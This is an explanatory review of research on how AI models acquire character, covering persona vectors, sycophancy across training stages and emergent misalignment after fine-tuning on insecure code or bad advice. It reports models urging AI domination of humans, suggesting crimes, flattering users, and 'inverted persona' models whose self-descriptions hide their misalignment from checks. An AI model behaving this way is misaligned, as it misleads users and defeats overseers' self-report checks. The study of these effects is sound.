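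### Moral self-correction and coherent preferences

In 2023, a group led by Deep Ganguli reported that moral self-correction, in which a model gives less biased or harmful answers when a prompt asks it to, appears in models with about 22 billion parameters or more. This is closer to an ability than a trait, because the model has to understand the request, recognise what would count as biased and change its answer. Whether a model avoids bias without being asked is a separate question.

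For the ability to reduce bias on request to count as emergent, small models would have to show no improvement when asked to avoid bias. That doesn't require them to be more biased, since a small model could give unbiased answers from the start and have nothing to correct. How sharply the ability appears is hard to judge if the tested sizes are far apart, because 22 billion parameters is only the smallest tested size at which the effect showed up. To check the metric, researchers could measure how much probability the model takes away from a stereotyped answer, instead of counting how often its choice changes. This might show that small models do respond to the request, but weakly.

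Predicting the model size at which moral self-correction appears would require knowing when models learn to follow instructions. The size needed to follow instructions fell about fiftyfold within a short time as training methods improved, so there is little reason to treat 22 billion parameters as a fixed requirement for moral self-correction.

Mantas Mazeika and his co-authors reported in 2025 that models' preferences become more coherent with scale. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, coherence requires that it also prefer A to C. A model could become more coherent in this sense whether it prefers kind outcomes or cruel ones.

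Better comprehension could produce the same trend without any change in the underlying preferences. Suppose that every model has the same ranking of three options. It follows the ranking on a share q of the comparisons, those it understands, and picks at random on the rest. Each choice then agrees with the ranking with probability p = (1 + q)/2, and the chance that the three choices form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is

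p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

A model that understands none of the comparisons gives circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, 25% of the time. The rate falls to 19% for a model that understands half of the comparisons and to 5% for one that understands 90%. A steep improvement in comprehension would therefore look like the sudden appearance of coherent values.

A trend of growing coherence doesn't by itself meet the tests of sharpness and unpredictability. Researchers would have to find a range of sizes over which coherence rises much faster than before, and show that scores on simple comprehension questions don't rise at the same point. They would also need a graded measure, because counting a model as coherent only if it produces no circles would bring back the problem of strict scoring.

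### OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, it described the model as larger than its predecessors, more natural to talk to and higher in emotional intelligence ("EQ"). This is the most direct claim by a developer that scale improves tone. The claim is plausible because a model that better understands what a user means can choose a more fitting reply.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. GPT-4.5 also differed from earlier models in other ways, including its training data and post-training, so people may have preferred its tone for those reasons. A comparison with one predecessor also can't show whether the improvement came gradually or at a threshold. And "EQ" combines recognising how someone feels, which is an ability, with responding kindly, which is a tendency. To show that size made the difference, OpenAI would have to give several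 sizes of one model the same data and post-training, then ask people to rate the replies without telling them which model wrote each one.

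## At what stage of training does a model acquire its character?

An assistant's tone could come from any stage of its training. The model learns from text by kind, rude and sarcastic people during pretraining, and developers then reward one way of replying during post-training. If researchers knew which stage matters most, they would know where to look for a threshold in tone.

### One character out of many

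In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to voice many personas during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, cite earlier versions of the idea from 2022 onwards.

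To predict how a story continues, a model has to work out what the characters know and want. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model had David give her a lukewarm reference. A base model can play a rough version of the Assistant in the same way. In 2021, researchers got one to do so by putting 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

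According to the theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. Suppose a base model assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a curt expert and 10% to it being a friendly helper, and that the helper is eight times as likely as the expert to open with a warm greeting. One training example with such a greeting raises the probability of the friendly helper to 47%, and a second raises it to 88%. This example is simpler than real training, and Marks and colleagues think that treating post-training purely as evidence about a character goes too far, partly because post-trained models contain a few internal features that their base models lack.

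The theory explains some odd results. A model that learned to use outdated names for birds also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When researchers told it to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. The theory also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in other areas.

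Assistants sometimes talk as if they were human, which developers have no obvious reason to encourage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues suggest that these models draw on the many human characters in their pretraining text.

Most of these explanations came after the results, and the theory might have fitted other outcomes too. For example, careless programmers probably write most insecure code, so the theory could also have explained a model that became careless but not malicious after training on it. A defender could reply that insecure code still makes malice more likely, which is enough for the theory to hold. Predictions made before training would be a better test.

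Assistants also make mistakes that a human character wouldn't. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first said this was incorrect, then said it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions who tries and fails to play a believable character. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

### Is there anything behind the character?

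Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. Some people picture the model as a "shoggoth", a monster with alien goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. A human-like character could also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays a part.

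Post-training may also create a simple mechanism for switching between characters, which Marks and colleagues call a router. Suppose a model can voice Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to voice an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive users even though neither character lies.

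One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect text outside its own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and flips a coin to choose between them. The model then completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed. It named the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability.

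The strictest operating-system view can't be right, because a model that only predicted text would have no reason to favour one side of the coin. The result doesn't decide between the other views. The underlying model (the "shoggoth") could share the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant character's traits could affect other text the model writes.

The theory doesn't predict how character changes with model size, which Marks and colleagues list as a question for future work. They also think that much longer post-training could give models goals that don't come from any character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but in their experience the theory was no less useful at the end of the year.

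### How to compute a persona vector

If post-training mainly selects a character, the base model should already represent that character's traits. Researchers can look for these traits with persona vectors, a method Runjin Chen and co-authors published in 2025.

To find the vector for a trait such as evil, researchers write some prompts that call for evil replies and others that call for harmless ones. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and show the intended behaviour. At one layer of the network, they average the activations over the tokens of the evil replies, do the same for the harmless replies, and subtract:

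v = (average activations on replies with the trait) − (average activations on replies with its opposite)

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token. If they had only two, the average activation might be (5, 6) for evil replies and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The persona vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. To measure the trait in a new reply, researchers calculate how far its activations extend in the vector's direction.

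They can also strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the activations h while the model writes, which is called steering:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. If μ is 10 and c is 0.5, the formula adds (3, 4). Steering is an important check because a difference between two averages might reflect something that only accompanies evil replies, such as their vocabulary. If adding the vector makes replies more evil, the direction does affect behaviour.

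### Traits appear early in pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines 17 pretraining checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a text about what he would do in a given situation.

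Usable steering vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the first checkpoints couldn't produce coherent text that showed the traits. The effect of steering towards evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was hard to bring out even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because evil is common online and simple to express, while humour takes more skill with language.

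The vectors kept changing during training, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, though those from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect. Post-training therefore didn't replace the model's representation of these traits, but it made some harder to bring out. Steering towards evil and sycophancy lost much of its effect during preference training, when a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies.

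Even successful steering had a limited effect. In a comparison of several ways to extract the evil vector, steering with the standard vector raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, which was trained on a different mix of data, and found vectors at its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Most of them also worked on the finished assistant, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it.

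These results suggest that OLMo did not suddenly acquire representations of evil, sycophancy and impoliteness late in pretraining, but they don't rule out a sudden change early on. The method works only on coherent text, so the first usable vectors may mark when the model became fluent. A sudden gain in fluency would then look like the sudden appearance of several traits.

The study also can't show whether there is a size threshold, because its two models are nearly the same size. A persona vector shows that a model can express a trait, but it doesn't show that the model tends to express it. For example, a base model may represent evil clearly but write evil replies only when a prompt calls for them.

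### Where the Assistant lies

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each role. They averaged the activations for each role, leaving out replies in which the model didn't play it. Then they used principal component analysis on these averages to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

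Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the differences between roles. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end, 3% of the full range from the edge. On the other main directions, it was much closer to the middle. The researchers had calculated the directions from the roles alone, so their method didn't itself put the Assistant near the edge.

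The Assistant axis is the difference between a model's average activations as the default Assistant and its average activations across all the roles. Lu and colleagues took this axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. They gave the base models openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant, the models more often continued as therapists or consultants and described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. An assistant's friendliness may therefore come partly from the kinds of people it resembles in the pretraining text.

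These findings support the persona selection model, but the evidence isn't fully independent. Jack Lindsey co-authored that theory, the original work on persona vectors and the Assistant axis study. This is part of why the results from Moskvoretskii's group at the Swiss university EPFL are valuable.

Even after post-training, a model's manner can shift considerably away from the Assistant within a single chat. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A researcher who measures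 character with coding questions may therefore get a different result from one who uses emotional ones.

In Qwen, the further a reply drifted from the Assistant, the more likely the model was to comply with a harmful request in the next turn. The role also mattered. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model complied more often when playing the demon.

To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position τ on the axis:

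h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has a length of 1, h·v is the current position. When τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which moves the position to 5. It leaves positions above 5 unchanged. Applying the formula at several layers reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play harmful characters, without lowering its overall performance on ability tests.

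### Why preference training might cause sycophancy

Sycophancy is a good test case because researchers disagree about which stage produces it. Many blame preference training. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and his co-authors reported that both people and the reward models trained to predict their choices often prefer well-written sycophantic replies. Developers use a reward model's scores to train the assistant, so the assistant could learn that agreeing is rewarded.

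Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this would happen. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training. It raises the probability of high-scoring replies but also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If r is the score of a reply and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, the ideal result is

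new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β·r)

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time. If every reply that agrees scores one point more than every reply that corrects the user, preference training will raise that rate to 40% when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the rate will rise to about 3% and 7%, respectively. Preference training can therefore greatly strengthen an existing habit but has much less effect on a model that nearly always corrects the user. If corrections score higher, the same process makes the model less sycophantic.

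Under weak training, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong training, it can rise even if agreeing replies score lower on average, because a few of them score extremely high. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing and correcting replies often scored differently, and these differences shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up.

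### What happens to sycophancy at each stage

The theory shows how preference training could amplify sycophancy, but not how sycophantic the model was beforehand. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured this in three models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, comes between pretraining and preference training.

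The researchers used three tests. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer on maths or medicine when the user objects. The second measures how often it takes the user's side on a matter of opinion, where a score of 50% is neutral. The third, a social test, measures how often it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct advice or accepts a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
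|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Objections | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Objections | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
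| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The social scores rose most during supervised fine-tuning, when every model validated users' feelings and avoided direct advice much more often than before. Of the behaviors tested, these two are the closest to tone.

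Yang and colleagues stress that after supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. This comparison understates the effect of preference training because it uses total scores rather than increases. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, and over a third of that increase (7.2 points) came from preference training.

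The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose opinion score rose 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That stage has no obvious connection to flattery, so a trait can change as a side effect of training for something else.

The researchers also extracted a sycophancy vector from each model and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples from supervised fine-tuning. In every model family, the four datasets with the highest averages also came from supervised fine-tuning. However, larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so people's preferences could have reached the new models through the replies they learned to imitate.

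Yao and colleagues trace one kind of sycophancy back to pretraining. In every base model they tested, a claim placed before the question shifted the answer, and a professor's claim shifted it more than an unreliable stranger's. They made ten comparisons between speakers and wordings, and in 196 of 200 cases the one with more influence on the base model also had more influence on the finished model. Some of this influence isn't deference, since merely mentioning that B is an option had at least half the effect of a professor saying the answer is B. Such claims also influenced answers in a further test on models with up to 72 billion parameters, with no sign that the effect requires a particular size in that range.

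The tendency to give in after an objection seems to come later. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, and every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did. Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training, while OLMo-2 gave in more often with each stage.

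### Where the studies disagree

Yang et al. and Yao et al. reach opposite conclusions about how base models respond to objections, though both tested the base model of Tülu 3. The base models in the table gave up 59–78% of their correct answers, while those Yao et al. tested mostly kept their answers.

The difference probably comes from the tests. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, which included reasons and citations, and had another model judge the replies. Yao and colleagues used a plain objection and read the probabilities of the answer letters. A base model continues text, and in ordinary text a speaker who hears a detailed rebuttal may well change their mind. In both studies, preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in.

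As Yao and colleagues point out, Sharma's group and Shapira and colleagues started from models that had already been through instruction tuning. These experiments could therefore show what preference training adds, but not how much of the behaviour was there before. The mechanism they propose is compatible with the audits, because under it the behaviour should increase only when agreement is rewarded. The disagreement is over how often this happens in practice.

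One of Yang and colleagues' findings supports the mechanism. In all three families, the preferred replies in the preference data activated the sycophancy vector more, on average, than the rejected ones did. This suggests that preference training should increase sycophancy in all three, but it often didn't. The reason may be that the averages cover every pair of replies, whereas the theory concerns only prompts in which the user is wrong.

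### Changing character on purpose

Each stage in these audits changes many things at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers start from one model and vary only the training they want to study.

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, made 11 variants of Llama-3-8B by continuing its pretraining on different kinds of writing, including legal, biomedical and literary texts. They took about 69 million tokens from each source, which is less than 1% of the text that OLMo had seen when its evil vector levelled off. They then gave the variants a multiple-choice personality test based on the Big Five.

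The researchers report that variants of the same base model, trained on different texts, had distinct personality profiles, and that those trained on texts with more commands tended to score higher on extraversion. Because the variants shared a base model, either the texts or chance must explain the differences. The role of commands is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from a few variants that also differed in many other ways.

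As with small models, the test scores may partly reflect comprehension, since most variants did worse than the original on general knowledge. The "Health Advisor" variant even fell from 70% to 62% on health questions. Han and colleagues also found that questionnaire scores predict decisions poorly, which is another reason for caution.

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and co-authors (2026) that measured behaviour instead. The researchers added more descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved worse when the added text showed AI behaving badly and better when it showed AI behaving well, and the effect persisted through post-training.

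Developers can also choose a model's character directly in post-training. In 2025, Sharan Maiya and co-authors published an open method for this, called character training. The same year, Lujain Ibrahim and her co-authors trained models to reply more warmly and found that they became less accurate, which counts against the idea that friendliness simply grows with ability.

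## Can tone or character change abruptly during further training?

Developers and their customers often train a finished assistant further, on examples of the task they want it to do. This fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size, so any threshold would have to be in something else, such as the number of training steps or the share of bad examples in the data. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. "Emergent" here means that the behaviour spread beyond the training task without anyone intending it. It doesn't imply that small models lack the behaviour or that the behaviour appears suddenly, though some researchers have claimed one or the other.

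### Insecure code and bad advice

In February 2025, Jan Betley and his co-authors reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the reply didn't mention. When they then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its replies were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected for their interesting answers, but the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

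Betley's group also trained a comparison model on secure code, and it stayed aligned. So did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. The effect also differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model can still refuse directly harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes.

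*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects didn't become misaligned. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it isn't simply a loss of that training.

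Some models also get worse after harmless fine-tuning. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4o score replies for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
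| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training Qwen3 on secure code alone produced about a third of the drop, so a study without this control would overstate the harm from the insecure examples.

### The search for a turning point

Edward Turner and his co-authors (2025) looked for the moment of change in a much simpler set-up. They kept the model's own parameters fixed and trained a small adapter. In its smallest version, the adapter changes a single matrix of parameters W to

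W + s · b·aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers and s is a fixed scale. Whatever the input, this adapter can only add some multiple of b, so b is the one direction in which training can push the model. Researchers can check whether b changes course at step t by calculating

cosine of the angle between (b at t+5 − b at t) and (b at t−5 − b at t)

The result is −1 if b is moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angle turn, and 1 if it reverses completely.

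Turner's group reported that the vector b rotated sharply during a short period of training, and that this accompanied a rapid change in the model's behaviour. They interpreted this as evidence of a phase transition.

Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) located the transition from the replies instead. They looked for the point in training when the distribution of a model's outputs changed fastest, which doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as misaligned. They then broke the change down with order parameters, a term from physics for quantities that tell two phases apart, as magnetisation does for a magnet. Their order parameters were plain-English questions about properties such as alignment or verbosity, which another model answered for each reply. They found that behaviour changed later than the peak in the gradient norm (the size of the adjustment that training calls for) would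 suggest. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change. The rest included changes in the style of the replies.

A later attempt to repeat Turner's result was less successful. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then good advice, then risky advice again. In the first phase, b turned sharply around step 200, but the turn didn't match the rise in misaligned replies. In later phases, b turned many times, whether the model was getting better or worse. However, the turn they describe comes from the single small adapter, while the misalignment scores come from a model with larger adapters throughout, so the mismatch is weaker evidence against Turner's result than it first appears.

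Rao and colleagues also found that an abrupt change of character can easily be an artefact. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through a second round of training on risky advice. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. Future work could check whether length contributed there too.

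### Gradual by one measure, late by another

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, plotted misalignment against loss on the fine-tuning data. In most cases, misalignment rose gradually as the loss fell, following a roughly logarithmic curve. Misalignment could still rise suddenly over training steps, because in some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

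Schreiber and Goldstein gave models 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had a judge score the completions from 0 to 10. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code at intervals over about 40 training steps. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap in scores stayed near zero until step 8, by which time the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill, and then widened sharply. Betley's group had already compared the effect to grokking, in which a model generalises long after it has learned the training task.

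But Schreiber and Goldstein date the onset to the first checkpoint with a statistically significant gap, so they could have missed a smaller gap that appeared earlier. The late onset also depends on the data. When they trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared at about 39% progress on average, compared with 93% for code. The test includes questions about harm and safety, which are closer to medical advice than to code, so some of this misalignment may be behavior the models learned directly.

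Most of these studies use a cut-off to count misaligned replies. Rao and colleagues, for example, counted a reply as misaligned only if the judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They collected 400 replies per checkpoint. Suppose a model has two possible replies to each question, one harmful and one harmless, and the log of the ratio between their probabilities rises steadily during training.

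| Log of the ratio, harmful to harmless | Chance of a harmful reply | Expected number in 400 replies |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| −6 | 0.2% | 1 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 7 |
| −2 | 12% | 48 |
| 0 | 50% | 200 |

The judge would find almost no harmful replies during the first half of this rise and many at the end. The same problem arises in a real model, which has many possible replies. Researchers could test whether token probabilities change suddenly by tracking this ratio for fixed pairs of replies, along with the activations and the judged replies, in the same training run. The existing studies can't show whether the change is equally sharp in all three because they used different models, data and measures. So far, the evidence that behaviour changes rapidly is better than the evidence that a sudden internal change causes it.

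### How much bad data does it take?

OpenAI's researchers studied GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which a person can interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". They then examined the model's activations while varying the mixture of good and bad answers in 6,000 fine-tuning examples.

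Misaligned replies appeared when bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, where the judge found no misalignment. The model therefore begins to change at a lower share of bad answers than the share at which misaligned replies appear. The same feature became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tests, though that model scored zero for misalignment on the main questions.

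The choice of test questions can also hide a change. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes. Between 10% and 30% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The harmless recipes could suppress open misalignment on general questions, but misaligned replies appeared when the prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes. These replies became more frequent as the share of poisoned recipes rose. A researcher who used only general questions might conclude that 10% was below the threshold for misalignment, even though the model had learned to behave badly in a narrower set of situations.

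Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) claim in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* to have found thresholds in GPT-4o across four subjects, but their paper contradicts itself. In the results section, they describe the effect of 10–25% incorrect data on moral alignment as insignificant, but in the conclusion they warn of a dramatic drop in safety at 10%. Their graphs support the results section, showing noticeable misalignment only above 75% incorrect data, and none for code.

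### Does the model have to be large?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, larger models tended to show more misalignment (a correlation of 0.67). Only two open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant effect in both of their training runs. The researchers suggest there is a capacity threshold.

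Their own numbers make this doubtful. Qwen3-235B passed the test because its alignment score fell by 1.02 points in one run and 1.21 in the other, compared with training on secure code. Llama-3.1-70B failed because its 0.99-point drop in the first run wasn't significant, though its score fell by 2.06 points in the second. The average drop was larger in the smaller model, which is supposed to be below the threshold. Much of the apparent gap between the two models comes from the cut-off for significance.

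Other training data produce the effect in far smaller models. Turner's group trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned replies 40% of the time. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment, all 12 models became misaligned, but the larger ones were affected more. Larger models therefore seem more susceptible, but the effect can't generally require 200 billion parameters.

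### What kind of character appears?

One explanation for the spread, from the persona selection model, is that bad advice is evidence that the Assistant is the kind of character who does other bad things too. OpenAI's results fit this. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned replies, and weakening the feature in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. Some reasoning models even mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the thoughts they wrote out before replying.

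Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad advice made between 17% and 35% of replies misaligned. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any fine-tuning, made 62% of replies misaligned. The feature is active on prompts meant to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself. The 62% is the highest result from many combinations of feature and strength, and only a fifth of the selected features had any effect. But randomly chosen features almost never did, so the misalignment isn't just damage from interfering with the network, and Gemma could already express a malicious character before fine-tuning.

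To see where such characters come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content clearly changed behaviour after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. This may be because only the question-and-answer format shows an assistant speaking in that character.

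If fine-tuning on bad data simply selected a villainous character, the resulting model should identify itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They showed each resulting model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, always picked the aligned AI, although the legal and security models gave harmful replies about as readily as the first group.

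The split was similar when the models had to recognise their own replies. The financial model recognised its very harmful replies as its own 99% of the time, while the insecure-code model did so 14% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues call the second type an "inverted persona". A personality questionnaire, or any safety check that relies on a model's description of itself, would miss it.

Costa and Vicente ask whether fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play other characters. They had each model play 100 different people and, as each person, answer every question in a moral values questionnaire ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. After fine-tuning, the characters were cruder and had fewer moderate opinions. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

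They also became less stable. In 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, the insecure-code model's answers varied by at least four points from one attempt to the next, compared with 2 for the secure-code model and none for the original. But an overall measure of repeatability fell by 75% on average across four model families after insecure code, and secure code alone caused a fall of 60%, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself. None of the models showed a detectable loss on the MMLU exam, which counts against a general decline in ability.

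### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reinforcement learning can give a model a new manner of writing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example replies. The training rewarded correct final answers to problems in subjects such as maths and coding, along with a required format. As training went on, the model's solutions grew longer and it went back over its steps more often. DeepSeek published an intermediate version's attempt at an algebra problem, in which the model broke off, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again.

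Nobody had rewarded the model for writing like this, so the style was unintended. In the version of the paper published in *Nature* later that year, DeepSeek also reported a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait". This resembles a threshold in training steps, although the word is only one sign of self-correction.

Zichen Liu and co-authors replied in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that base models already wrote this way. They found similar self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning. Training made an existing habit more frequent, so the style fails the test of absence. They also identified a flaw in the training formula that could explain some of the extra length. The formula divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its number of tokens, which favours longer wrong answers. Each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the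 penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one.

The change still matters. R1-Zero became much better at maths during the same training, and a habit that appears in most replies affects users differently from one that appears in a few. But the "aha moment" example can't show when the habit began, because DeepSeek picked it from a very large number of solutions.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

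The best-known sudden change of tone in a deployed assistant came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

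According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal may also have encouraged sycophancy directly, because users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

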